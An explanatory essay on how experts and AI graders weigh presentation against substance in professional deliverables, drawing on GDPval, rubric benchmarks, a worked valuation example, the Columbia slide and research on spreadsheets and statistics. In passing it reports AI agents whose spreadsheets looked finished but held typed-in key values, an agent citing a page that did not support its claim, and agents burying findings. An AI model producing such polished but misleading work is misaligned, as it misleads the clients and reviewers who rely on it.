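# When presentation quality is a legitimate part of the value of professional work

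## How experts grade professional work, and why polish is disputed

Much professional work ends in a deliverable, a finished file that the professional hands over and the client acts on, such as a lawyer's memo, an accountant's spreadsheet or a consultant's slide deck. AI models now produce all these kinds of deliverables, and the people who build, buy and test the models want to know how good the files are. To find out, they give the same task to a model and a human professional, or to two models, and ask a grader to judge the results. The grader may be a person who does that job for a living or another AI model (an AI grader), which is cheaper and faster.

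Graders see a deliverable's substance and its presentation quality together. Substance is the facts, calculations, reasoning and advice. Presentation quality is how well the order, wording, layout and visual form serve the reader. A deliverable can also have polish, a finished, professional look that may or may not help the reader. A clear table helps readers find the price, but a colour gradient behind the title doesn't help them at all. Graders often prefer the better-presented of two deliverables, and people disagree about how to interpret that preference. Some think the graders are right, because a client pays for a document that someone can use. Others think appearance has distorted a measurement of whether the work is correct.

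### Comparing two deliverables, or scoring one

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees a request, any source files and two deliverables for the same task, and picks the better one or calls a tie. A side's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. When a model is compared with a human, the way ties are counted can change whether the model appears better. Suppose the model's deliverable beats the human's in 40 comparisons out of 100, ties in 15 and loses in 45. The model's win rate is 40% if only wins count and 55% if ties count too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for measuring models), notes that the public leaderboard for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, reports both figures.

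A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, that a grader uses to check one deliverable at a time. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents from the company Surge AI, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 each. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). In September 2026, the firm reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 31% of attempts (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

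Graders who compare pieces of work decide for themselves how much a wrong figure weighs against a confusing layout, and never have to state the weights, whereas a rubric's author decides this in advance. Layout therefore counts in a comparison unless someone tells the graders to ignore it, but counts in a rubric only if the author includes it. But because a rubric's criteria are fixed, a grader who spots a serious mistake that none of them covers has nowhere to record it.

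Some tests use both rubrics and comparisons. AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis runs on 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, checks each deliverable against a pass/fail rubric. AI graders also compare submissions to judge which has the deeper and better-structured analysis and, separately, which is more professionally presented. These categories overlap, since structure counts as analysis here but could as easily count as presentation. The separate scores can move in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored well above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the rubric checks and analysis but below it on presentation, where GPT-5.6 Sol still led every other model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest presentation score but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the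 overall ranking.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the main example of grading by human experts. The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From these they chose the 44 mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, including lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and concierges. OpenAI then hired people with at least four years in those jobs, and 14 on average, to turn real assignments into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the expert produced. One task calls for a reservations manual for a private golf club. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them. Human experts needed an average of 404 minutes, or nearly seven hours, to do each of the 220.

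The published win rates come from those 220 tasks. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three graders compared each one with the human expert's version, for nine comparisons per task and close to 2,000 per model. The graders worked in the occupation that the task came from. They saw the request, the reference files and the unlabeled deliverables, ranked the deliverables, and wrote down their reasons. On average, a comparison took over an hour, and a grader's first review of a given task took 109 minutes. Graders therefore had time to open the source files and redo a calculation, but the times alone don't establish whether they did.

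The blinding was slightly imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but left the content unchanged, so a grader with a prejudice about AI work could sometimes have recognized it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Patwardhan and colleagues write that graders often consider structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness. They list this subjectivity among the test's advantages. The graders' written reasons suggest that presentation affected the results. OpenAI sorted these reasons by theme and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to the human expert most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files before submitting, largely for visible defects, made graders prefer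 its work more often.

How far can one trust a single grader's verdict? OpenAI measured this by scoring each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders, with scores H₁ and H₂, is then

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

averaged over pairs of graders and over deliverables. Two graders who pick the same side score 1, two who pick opposite sides score 0, and a win against a tie counts as half agreement. Human graders reached 71%. The number sounds better than it is, because two graders who tossed coins to pick a winner would reach 50%. People in the same occupation, after an hour or more with the same files, agreed well beyond chance and still differed often. The figure carries no reasons with it. One grader may have caught an error that the other missed, or both may have seen the same file and cared differently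 about how it looked.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose files were easiest to distinguish from the human expert's. When the two deliverables are closer in quality, the verdict probably depends more on what the grader chooses to weigh.

OpenAI also trained an AI grader to imitate the experts on the public tasks. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time by the same measure, five points below the human figure, and did worse on the output of OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts to grade GDPval.

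Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the 2025 results, with graders judging its deliverable as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. It stood out on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude did best on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led, although plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the other tasks.

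Those numbers are out of date. A 2026 conference poster on the test by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74%, counting ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 23, 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, also counting ties.

After April, OpenAI's launch announcements stopped reporting win rates against human experts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, instead gives ratings from GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis's adaptation of the test, in which AI graders compare deliverables. The ratings use Elo, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,759.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,747.8, a gap that under the usual Elo formula gives Claude Fable 5 about a 52% chance of winning any one comparison. The September announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has no GDPval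 result of either kind, and Artificial Analysis measured that model about 45 points below its predecessor on GDPval-AA v2. These Elo ratings rank models against one another but do not show how often a working accountant would prefer the model's spreadsheet to a colleague's, which is what the April percentages estimate.

The benchmark is still used for other purposes. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2, 2026), by two of the company's economists, compares gains on GDPval with the growth in business use of its strongest models. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more tended to shift more of their use to those models, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The correlation is weak and, with only 19 departments, could easily be due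 to chance. But the comparison does show that people read these scores as a forecast of what customers will want. OpenAI also sells those customers polish, promising "polished documents, spreadsheets, and presentations" in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

### Two memos, one price

An invented case reduces the disagreement to a single choice. A buyer has decided to price a company at eight times last year's earnings, minus the company's debt. The company earned $40m last year and owes $70m. The buyer asks for a short memo advising what to pay.

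Memo A is a page of text without headings or tables, and the price comes in the last paragraph. Memo B is well laid out, with the recommendation at the top, headings, and a table that shows the calculation. But the table starts from the wrong number, next year's forecast earnings of $46m.

| | Memo A | Memo B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings used | $40m (last year) | $46m (next year's forecast) |
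| Times 8 | $320m | $368m |
| Less debt of $70m | $250m | $298m |

Memo A's price of $250m is correct, but Memo B's price of $298m is $48m, or 19%, too high. Memo B's earnings figure is only 15% too high, but the percentage error is larger in the price because the debt subtracted from the company's value doesn't grow with earnings. The error is material, meaning it is large enough to change what a reasonable reader would decide. A buyer willing to pay $250m might walk away at $298m, or might overpay by $48m.

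A rubric could rank either memo first, depending on what it checks. Suppose it checks whether a memo uses last year's earnings, subtracts the debt, arrives at $250m, and puts the price at the top. Memo A passes three of these four checks and Memo B passes two. If the rubric adds one check for headings and another for a table that shows the calculation, Memo B passes four of six and Memo A still passes three. Whoever wrote the two extra checks has reversed the ranking, perhaps without thinking about wrong prices at all.

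Suppose a grader in a pairwise comparison prefers Memo B. The grader may be biased toward its layout, which should have counted for little beside a wrong price, and would have chosen B even if someone had pointed out the error. Or the grader may have noticed the forecast figure and reasoned that a colleague could replace 46 with 40 in a minute, while Memo A would need rewriting before anyone could send it to a board. People can dispute that judgment, but it is a judgment about the work. The grader may also have missed the error because the table looked orderly and its arithmetic was correct, so they did not go back to check which year the earnings came from. In that case, the grader has sound priorities and would have picked A if they had seen the mistake.

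The preference for B could reflect a bias, a defensible judgment or a missed error. The verdict alone is not enough to tell which, because a grader would choose B in all three cases.

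## What counts as presentation quality

Memo B's opening recommendation, table, headings and general look are all part of its presentation. Some of these help a buyer and some may not, but a single mark for presentation doesn't show which ones the grader liked.

A feature is part of presentation quality if removing it, with the rest of the file unchanged, would make the reader learn less, act more slowly or have more trouble catching errors. Otherwise it is decoration and adds only polish. The features that graders notice fall into five kinds.

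| Kind | Memo | Slide deck | Spreadsheet | What the reader loses without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files that open and display properly | Letters appear as letters, not black squares | All the text fits on the slide | The workbook opens and the columns show whole numbers | Content |
| Order and emphasis | The price comes in the first line | Each slide's title gives its finding | A summary sheet comes first | Time |
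| Traceable sources and formulas | A citation follows each figure | A source line sits under each chart | The price is a formula that draws on the earnings cell | A way to catch errors |
| Conventions of the trade | The heading gives author, recipient and date | The deck follows the firm's template | Typed inputs are blue and formulas black | Time, and sometimes a check |
| Decoration | An ornamental border | A colour gradient behind the title | Fill colours that carry no meaning | Nothing |

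A reader learns nothing from a file that won't open. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tested AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on remote-work projects. It found corrupted files in 17.6% of AI deliverables, and counted incomplete work (35.7%) and poor quality (45.6%) separately. Strong models now rarely fail this way, at least on simpler tasks. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 everyday digital jobs, such as comparing products and planning trips. Four high-scoring setups failed to deliver a valid output file in 0.3% of runs, compared with 7.1% for six cheap ones.

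The gap between strong and cheap setups almost disappeared when it came to putting findings where a reader would see them. Sometimes an agent looked into something the user needed to know, then left it out of the files or mentioned it where the user was unlikely to notice. Strong setups lost points for this on 9.0 of every 100 scored components, and cheap ones on 9.6. Huang and colleagues put leaving a finding out and burying it in one category, which makes sense because a reader who never reaches a warning on page 30 is no better off than one who was given no warning.

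Traceability matters most in spreadsheets, where two files can look identical and behave differently. If the cell for Memo B's price holds a formula, a reviewer who changes the earnings from 46 to 40 sees the price fall from $298m to $250m. If someone typed 298 into the cell, the price doesn't change, and the file doesn't show where it came from. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) had investment bankers write rubrics for 100 of their own tasks and tested nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on client readiness and presentation, at 63%. Its spreadsheets looked promising, but inspecting the cells showed that most of the key values were typed in, which Lau and colleagues call absolutely unacceptable in investment banking. The task instructions in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a study of financial models built by agents, forbid this and require a live formula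 in every forecast cell.

Citations can fail in a similar way. In EverydayBench, one agent had to list robotics professors whose lab pages showed a current PhD student. It named a student and cited the lab's home page, which showed neither the student nor the professor. Such a citation makes the file look traceable but doesn't help the reader.

### Conventions and decoration

Some conventions help the reader, and others mainly show that the writer belongs to the profession. Marking inputs in blue lets a reviewer see which cells to check against the source documents. House colours are closer to decoration. One agent in BankerToolBench made a pitch deck with Netflix's red as a main accent colour, and failed a criterion that called for the bank's standard blue. The client would have learned just as much from the red deck, but a senior banker would have had to spend time recolouring it before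 sending it.

Sometimes the next user of a file is software, and a formatting difference that a person might barely notice can make the file unusable. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of agents on companies' production tasks, describes reasonable analyses that scored poorly because their format didn't work in the next step of the process.

*FinReportBench* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much weight a profession can put on its conventions. Three senior finance professionals reviewed 75 model-written research reports and gave every one the lowest score, 1 out of 5, although the prose was generally fluent. They checked first that a report was readable and unbroken, then that it looked like institutional research rather than a webpage or slide deck, and then components such as disclosures and sources. In the main test of nine models, none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, nearly all the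 reports passed the basic checks, but the best model averaged 40 out of 100 on looking like institutional research.

Tang and colleagues point out that a webpage-like report with polished charts could do well on a broad presentation score without naming a publisher or analyst. This omission matters under the removal test because the reader doesn't know who is responsible for the advice. A model can't fix it by inventing an analyst, since that would replace an omission with a false statement. When Tang and colleagues developed instructions to improve models' writing, they rejected any rule that would require a model to name an analyst it had no basis for naming.

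Whether a feature is decoration also depends on the reader. A photograph adds nothing to a board paper on debt covenants, but in a sales pitch it might keep people listening. If they would stop listening without it, they would learn less, so the photograph passes the removal test. *UniPPTBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated presentations, scores how well a deck holds attention separately from its visual consistency and from rendering defects. Experiments with readers are a better guide to what holds attention than guesses.

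How much of a grade goes to presentation depends on which of these kinds one counts. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) sorts 8,915 criteria from GDPval's official rubrics by subject. Only 4.2% concern visual or layout quality, while 5.9% concern numerical claims and 86.6% concern content coverage. A criterion about a source line or a required heading could easily fall under content coverage, so presentation in the wider sense probably accounts for more than 4.2%.

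### Where layout becomes substance

Layout can also misinform. Suppose Memo B had a bar chart of last year's $40m earnings beside the $46m forecast, with an axis that started at $38m. The bars would be 2 and 8 units high, so growth of 15% would look like a fourfold increase, even though every label was correct. A designer could fix the chart in seconds, but until then a buyer who relied on the bars would overestimate the forecast growth.

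One way to separate presentation from substance is by the effect on the reader. A flaw is an error in substance if it leaves a reasonable reader with a false belief, even if the fix is to redraw a figure, and a flaw in presentation if it only slows readers down or leaves them without information.

*PPTBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild a slide as editable objects, applies much the same principle. One agent's copy looked convincing at full size, but it replaced a feedback path below the diagram with a short upward arrow. This changed the process the diagram described, and the slide scored zero. *SlideLab* (2026), a system for making and evaluating scientific slides, counts both sorts of flaw together as figure errors, whether a figure is fabricated or illegible. An audience that can't read a figure has to go back to the paper, but a fabricated figure may leave them believing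 something false.

Inconsistent figures for the same measure are an error in substance, even if they look like a proofreading matter, because at least one of them must be wrong. For example, a pitchbook in BankerToolBench gave a company's revenue for the last twelve months as $189.5bn on one slide and $201.0bn on the next.

Caveats are harder to classify, because their position affects who reads them. Suppose a footnote in Memo B explained that the earnings figure was next year's forecast. A careful reader could then see that the memo departed from the buyer's instructions and work out the right price, but a buyer who read only the table would still offer $298m. Putting the caveat in a footnote is an error in substance if a reasonable buyer would skip it, and a grader can't judge that without knowing who will read the memo and how closely.

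*DeliverBench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage professional projects, includes a case from an audit of a company's IT controls. The summary disclosed that nobody had verified the population, the full set of records from which auditors draw their samples. But the conclusion in the detailed workpaper was still that the population was complete. A colleague who relied on the workpaper would miss the problem that a manager would see in the summary. Placing the caveat better wouldn't have been enough, because the workpaper's conclusion also had to change.

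### Broken files in GDPval

GPT-5 lost to human experts mainly because of formatting, and an experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues suggests that the problem was basic visual defects rather than plain or ugly design. They wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to convert every page and slide to an image before submitting, check for text or graphics that were cut off, overlapping, blank or hard to read, and fix any it found. They also told it not to use a special hyphen character that displays badly on some computers.

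With the new prompt, GPT-5 visually inspected its deliverables 97% of the time, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in over half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate against the human experts rose by 5 percentage points.

A black square where a letter should be is a defect of the first kind in the table, a file that doesn't display properly. A grader who marks a file down for this, or for a slide with half a sentence missing, is penalizing a defect rather than rewarding the rival file's looks. Because such defects were so common, many of the losses that GDPval's graders attributed to formatting were probably due to broken files, which a client would also have objected to.

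The 5 points don't cleanly measure this effect, because the same prompt also asked GPT-5 to write concisely and to check the finished deliverable against the request. Patwardhan and colleagues say the prompt encouraged rigorous checks for correctness too. Any of these could have won over a grader even if GPT-5 had repaired no slides.

Most of the losing files were still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but the human's was stronger. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the new grader thought GPT-5's version was better. These ratings cover all losses, including those unrelated to formatting, but they make it unlikely that broken files account for all the formatting losses. Some of the losing files probably worked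 and were just harder to use or less attractive.

The mix of formatting complaints has probably changed since GPT-5 came out in 2025. If strong models now almost always deliver files that open, as the EverydayBench results suggest, a complaint about formatting in late 2026 is more likely to concern order, convention or looks. Slides still have small display faults, though. PPTBench copies that kept the original's meaning lost more points for text that wrapped onto an extra line than for any other flaw.

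### Presentation value and masking

The removal test identifies what a feature does for a reader, but not whether a particular grader overlooked a mistake. To find that out, one can ask whether the grader would still prefer the deliverable after learning of every error in both it and its rival. Disclosing only the preferred deliverable's errors would bias the comparison against it. If the grader would still prefer it because of how well the file serves its reader, the preference reflects presentation value. If the grader would switch, and the presentation had hidden an error, the verdict was a case of masking. Four versions of the two memos show how this works.

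**Both memos are correct.** Memo B uses $40m and reaches $250m, as Memo A does. The grader has no errors to learn about, so a preference for B remains and there is no masking. The preference may be based on the memo's table and order, or on the colour of its headings. Asking the question doesn't show which, so the removal test is still necessary.

**Only the plain memo is correct.** This is the original pair. The verdict was a case of masking if Memo B's tidy table hid the error in the forecast figure and the grader switches to Memo A after learning of it. If the grader still prefers Memo B because the error is quick to fix, it was not masking.

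**Both memos are wrong.** Suppose both use the forecast and advise $298m, and Memo A doesn't show its calculation. A grader who knows about the error can reasonably still prefer Memo B, because its table shows the 46 and a colleague could catch the mistake there. Neither memo is fit to send, though, and the grader's preference shows only which one is better. Suppose instead that Memo A uses the right earnings but leaves out the debt, and advises $320m. A grader who hears only about Memo B's error might switch to Memo A, whose price is even further off.

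Memo A has the right price, but black squares have replaced all its digits. Memo B gives the price as 46 instead of 40. An informed grader might still choose Memo B, because its price is easy to correct and Memo A's can't be read at all. This grader knows about the error, so the choice doesn't depend on presentation hiding it. If Memo A displays properly in another program, the grader has good reason to switch to it.

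A switch shows that the grader had missed an error or given it too little weight, but the same person might have missed the 46 in a plain paragraph. To tell whether the layout was to blame, we would need an experiment that measures how often graders miss the same error in a plain version.

### Can an informed preference be mistaken?

Philosophers have long tried to define what is good for a person as what that person would want if better informed. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. The objections to such theories also apply to graders.

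If a grader still prefers a memo after learning all the relevant facts, the preference doesn't come from a missed error, but it may still be a poor guide to value. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent person whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepted that counting grass was the good for that person, but many readers take the case as a reason to doubt that informed desire is enough to make something good. Similarly, a grader might know that Memo B's figure is $48m too high and still prefer the memo for the gradient behind its title. This isn't masking, because the grader knows about the error. It isn't presentation value either, because a buyer would lose nothing if the gradient disappeared.

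J. David Velleman raised a different problem in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988). The same facts can move a person differently depending on how they are represented, and no single way of representing them is obviously correct. A list of errors has this problem too, because its wording is itself a kind of presentation. "The earnings figure is for the wrong year" and "the client would overpay by $48m" could describe the same mistake, and a grader might keep Memo B after reading the first but drop it after reading the second. The wording matters because masking includes underrating an error as well as missing it. A grader looking at a handsome table can know that the year is wrong and never work out how much the client would overpay as a result. Stating each error's effect on the decision helps, but the writer of the list still has to choose how to word it.

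Peter Railton's version of the theory, in "Moral Realism" (1986), suggests a better way to word the question. Railton holds that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual, less informed one to want. A grader with a list of errors is in a similar position to an informed self advising a less informed one, since the grader can correct the 46 and a client without the list can't. The grader should therefore say which memo to give a reader who hasn't seen the list. If the reader is a colleague whose job is to check every input before the memo goes out, Memo B may still be the better choice. If the memo goes straight to a buyer who will act on the price, the grader should choose Memo A.

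## The case that presentation is part of the value

A grader who asks which memo to give a particular reader is already treating the reader's needs as part of the memo's quality. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Professional work is valuable for what it lets its user do.
2. To do anything with a deliverable, users must find what matters in it, understand it, check it and act on it.
3. Presentation affects how well they can do each of these things.
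4. So presentation is part of the value of the work.

Some work seems valuable even if nobody reads it, such as a legal opinion that a board commissions mainly to show that it took advice. But the value of unread work can still depend on a possible reader. No one will open an audit firm's files unless a regulator asks, but the files would fail at their job if the regulator couldn't follow them. The reader also may not be the client. A company pays for its own audit, for example, but the main users of the audit report are the investors who rely on the company's accounts.

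Layout is a means to the value of a memo, but so are facts and calculations. The buyer in the two-memo case wants to pay the right price, and a correct figure matters because it leads to that. If Memo B's table didn't count as part of the value because it is only a means, like the envelope a memo comes in, then Memo A's arithmetic wouldn't count either.

The value of presentation depends on the substance, though. Putting the price in the first line helps the buyer act on it, which is good if the price is $250m and bad if it is $298m. Showing the calculation helps the buyer check the price, which is most useful when the price is wrong.

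Evidence that presentation affects what readers find, understand, check and do comes from several professions, and is much better in some than in others.

### The Columbia slide

During the space shuttle Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off and hit its wing. The shuttle broke apart on re-entry, killing all seven crew members. While it was in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team had estimated the damage with Crater, a model of how debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and presented their analysis on slides from Boeing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of those slides with comments by Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of information.

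The decisive fact was that the foam was far bigger than anything in the tests behind the model, so the model's predictions meant little. The slide did contain this fact. Its last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches and the volume of the test pieces as 3. Readers had to get to the bottom of the slide and then divide one number by the other to learn that the foam was 640 times larger. (Later analysis put the figure at 400.)

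Readers had little reason to get that far. The title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Engineers call an estimate conservative when it errs on the side of caution, so a hurried manager could take the title to mean that the tiles were probably safe. The title actually referred to the choice of test models. Below it, the engineers had spread 11 simple sentences over six levels of hierarchy and put the comparison of volumes near the lowest level, as a detail under a more general point.

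The wording made things worse. "Significant" or "significantly" appeared five times, and Tufte noted that the meaning ranged from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone on board. The line stating that damage to the tiles was possible at sufficient mass and velocity referred to the damage only as "it". Tufte proposed the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

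If the title led a reasonable manager to believe that the tiles were safe, it was an error of substance. The two volumes were included but placed where readers were unlikely to notice them, which was a failure of presentation.

It is less clear that the slide changed the outcome. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that a senior manager could easily have read it without realizing that it described a threat to life, but this was the Board's inference, not testimony from a reader. There were other causes, and even a perfect slide might have made no difference to people who had already decided. Managers had refused the team's request for images of the wing. The briefing, which took 40 minutes even after cuts, was reduced to a three-minute item at the Mission Management Team's meeting, where the leader rushed toward the conclusion that there was no safety issue. Emails from worried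 engineers never reached that team.

The case shows how a reader can miss a crucial fact because of its placement and wording, but not how often this happens. Tufte points out in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports* that two review boards looked at hundreds of NASA's slide decks and concluded that technical reports were better for engineering. That is informed opinion, but neither board compared decisions made from slides with decisions made from reports.

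The case also doesn't show that polish adds value. Tufte later criticized an engineers' slide deck about foam, used in preparing for a 2006 shuttle flight. Its summary slide had five sets of orange drop shadows and four wavy purple colour fields. Every slide carried three logos, and branding and repetitive titles took up about a fifth of the space. Tufte thought the deck looked more like marketing than engineering. Yet after reading some of the public documents on the flight, Tufte said their own vote would have been to launch, so poor slides don't always mean a poor decision.

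### Spreadsheets that someone else can check

Financial modellers have written standards for usable spreadsheets. One is FAST, which stands for flexible, appropriate, structured and transparent. *FAST Standard 02c* (2019) tells modellers to use simple formulas that other modellers and non-modellers can understand, because people can be confident in a model only if its logic and layout are clear. The *Financial Modelling Code* (2024) from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) gives similar advice in more detail. It asks modellers to keep inputs, calculations and outputs apart, on separate sheets or in marked sections of one sheet, and to enter each input in only one place.

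The two-memo case shows the reason for the rule about inputs. If Memo B's author had typed the forecast earnings of $46m into three sheets, a colleague who corrected one figure would leave the other two wrong. ICAEW's *Intro to Financial Modelling Part 2* warns that users can easily forget to update scattered inputs, but adds that keeping inputs beside the calculations can help in a small model.

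Consistent formulas make a financial model faster to check. Hayes (2020), in *Intro to Financial Modelling*, calls it a golden rule that one formula should cover a whole row. A model with 200 rows and 60 monthly columns has 12,000 cells, and a reviewer has to look at all of them if formulas might vary within a row. If each row uses one formula, the reviewer only has to read 200 formulas and run a quick test that no cell departs from its row.

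ICAEW also tells modellers not to hide sheets or intermediate calculations, and says that formatting for its own sake is unnecessary. Bankers often mark inputs with a blue font, but ICAEW recommends a fill colour or border and says that font colour alone isn't enough. It also asks for a key so that readers know what each format means.

These rules are based on what experienced people agree on. ICAEW compared seven existing methodologies and consulted more than a dozen organizations, but it doesn't cite experiments showing that the rules help reviewers find more errors.

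Existing experiments test only parts of the question. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel, Johnson and colleagues had 113 MBA students look for errors planted in a spreadsheet. Students found about 55% of the errors on paper and about 45% on a screen. The medium made a difference, but the study didn't compare a well-organized model with a messy one. In *Using a Structured Design Approach to Reduce Risks in End User Spreadsheet Development* (2000), Janvrin and Morrison found that students who planned their workbooks with a structured method made fewer mistakes in linking one sheet to another, which is evidence about making errors rather than finding them.

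A modeller can name cells so that a formula reads "Earnings × Multiple" instead of "B4 × B7". The named version is easier to read, and ICAEW recommends clear names where they are appropriate. But McKeever and McDaid, in *How Do Range Names Hinder Novice Spreadsheet Debugging Performance?* (2010), found that inexperienced users were worse at fixing errors in spreadsheets with named cells. One possible reason is that readers see from the name what a formula should refer to and don't check what it does refer to. They could then miss that a cell named "Earnings" contains the forecast.

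The case for the full FAST or ICAEW layout therefore depends mostly on reasoning about how reviewers work. For some rules, such as using live formulas instead of typed results, this reasoning is convincing enough without an experiment.

### The same statistics in two formats

Medicine has the best experiments, because researchers there have kept the facts the same and changed only how they express them. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) describes a study of 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf with an average of 14 years in practice. Each physician worked through four problems, estimating in each the chance that a patient who had tested positive for a disease really had it. Two problems gave the statistics as probabilities and two as natural frequencies, which are counts of people as one would meet them in practice. The researchers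 varied which problems came in which format.

For a test for colorectal cancer, the two versions were as follows.

| Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3% of people have the cancer | 30 of every 10,000 people have the cancer |
| 50% of people with the cancer test positive | 15 of those 30 test positive |
| 3% of people without the cancer test positive | 300 of the other 9,970 test positive |

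With probabilities, the physician needs Bayes' rule, which divides the share of people who have the cancer and test positive by the share of all people who test positive:

(0.003 × 0.5) ÷ (0.003 × 0.5 + 0.997 × 0.03) = 0.048

With natural frequencies, the same answer comes from 15 ÷ (15 + 300). Either way, a patient with a positive result has about a 5% chance of having the cancer.

The physicians reasoned correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given natural frequencies. They also spent about 25% more time on the probability versions. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that, on the colorectal cancer problem, the 24 physicians who saw probabilities gave answers from 1% to 99%, while 16 of the 24 who saw natural frequencies got it right. A doctor who believes a positive result means a 99% chance of cancer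 will give very different advice from one who knows the chance is 5%.

Natural frequencies already include some of the multiplication, so a writer who uses them has arguably done part of the analysis as well as changing the presentation. Data from Hoffrage and Gigerenzer help separate the two effects. They gave 96 medical students and new interns the same four problems in different formats, including one with the probabilities already combined. The share of correct answers was 18% with ordinary probabilities, 50% with combined ones and 57% with standard natural frequencies, so most of these students' gain could have come from having less to calculate. In an earlier study, laypeople answered 16% correctly with ordinary probabilities, 28% with combined ones and 46% with natural frequencies, so the format itself also seems to help.

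A writer who knows the answer should state it, and can then give the frequencies so that a reader can see where the 5% comes from.

Other researchers have found the same effect, though most readers still fail to solve the problems. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that a meta-analysis found success rates of 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. They found that many people given frequencies converted them back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder calculation. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, describe the effect as well replicated but say its size depends on readers' education and skill with numbers.

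The format of evidence can also change a verdict. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer report that 3% of law students and jurists reasoned correctly about DNA evidence when they saw probabilities, compared with 45% when they saw natural frequencies. Those who saw probabilities were also more likely to convict.

### Do readable briefs win?

Courts require lawyers to present their written arguments, or briefs, in a set format. In the US federal courts of appeals, a main brief can have at most 13,000 words if the lawyer uses the word limit instead of the page limit. Proportionally spaced type must be at least 14-point, with double spacing and one-inch margins. The brief needs a table of contents, a summary of the argument, and citations to the pages of the record that support its factual claims. The party that appeals uses a blue cover and the other side uses a red one, so a judge with a stack of paper briefs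 can tell at a glance which side wrote each one.

Whether good presentation helps a client win is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. Long and Christensen, in *Does the Readability of Your Brief Affect Your Chance of Winning an Appeal?* (2011), found no link between readability scores and the outcomes of appeals. Spencer and Feldman, in *Words Count* (2018), did find a link in motions for summary judgment, in which one side asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. That side tended to win more often when its brief was more readable than its opponent's. But lawyers who write well may also be better at choosing and preparing cases, so the readable prose might not have caused the wins.

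The null result is weaker evidence against presentation than it may seem, because of what readability formulas measure. A common one, Flesch Reading Ease, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

where higher scores mean easier text. Cutting the average sentence from 25 words to 20 raises the score by about five points. Putting the main argument first doesn't change it at all, and neither would shuffling the sentences into random order. Long and Christensen also found that briefs differ little in readability, which leaves little room for an effect to show up. Court rules probably make briefs more alike in other respects too.

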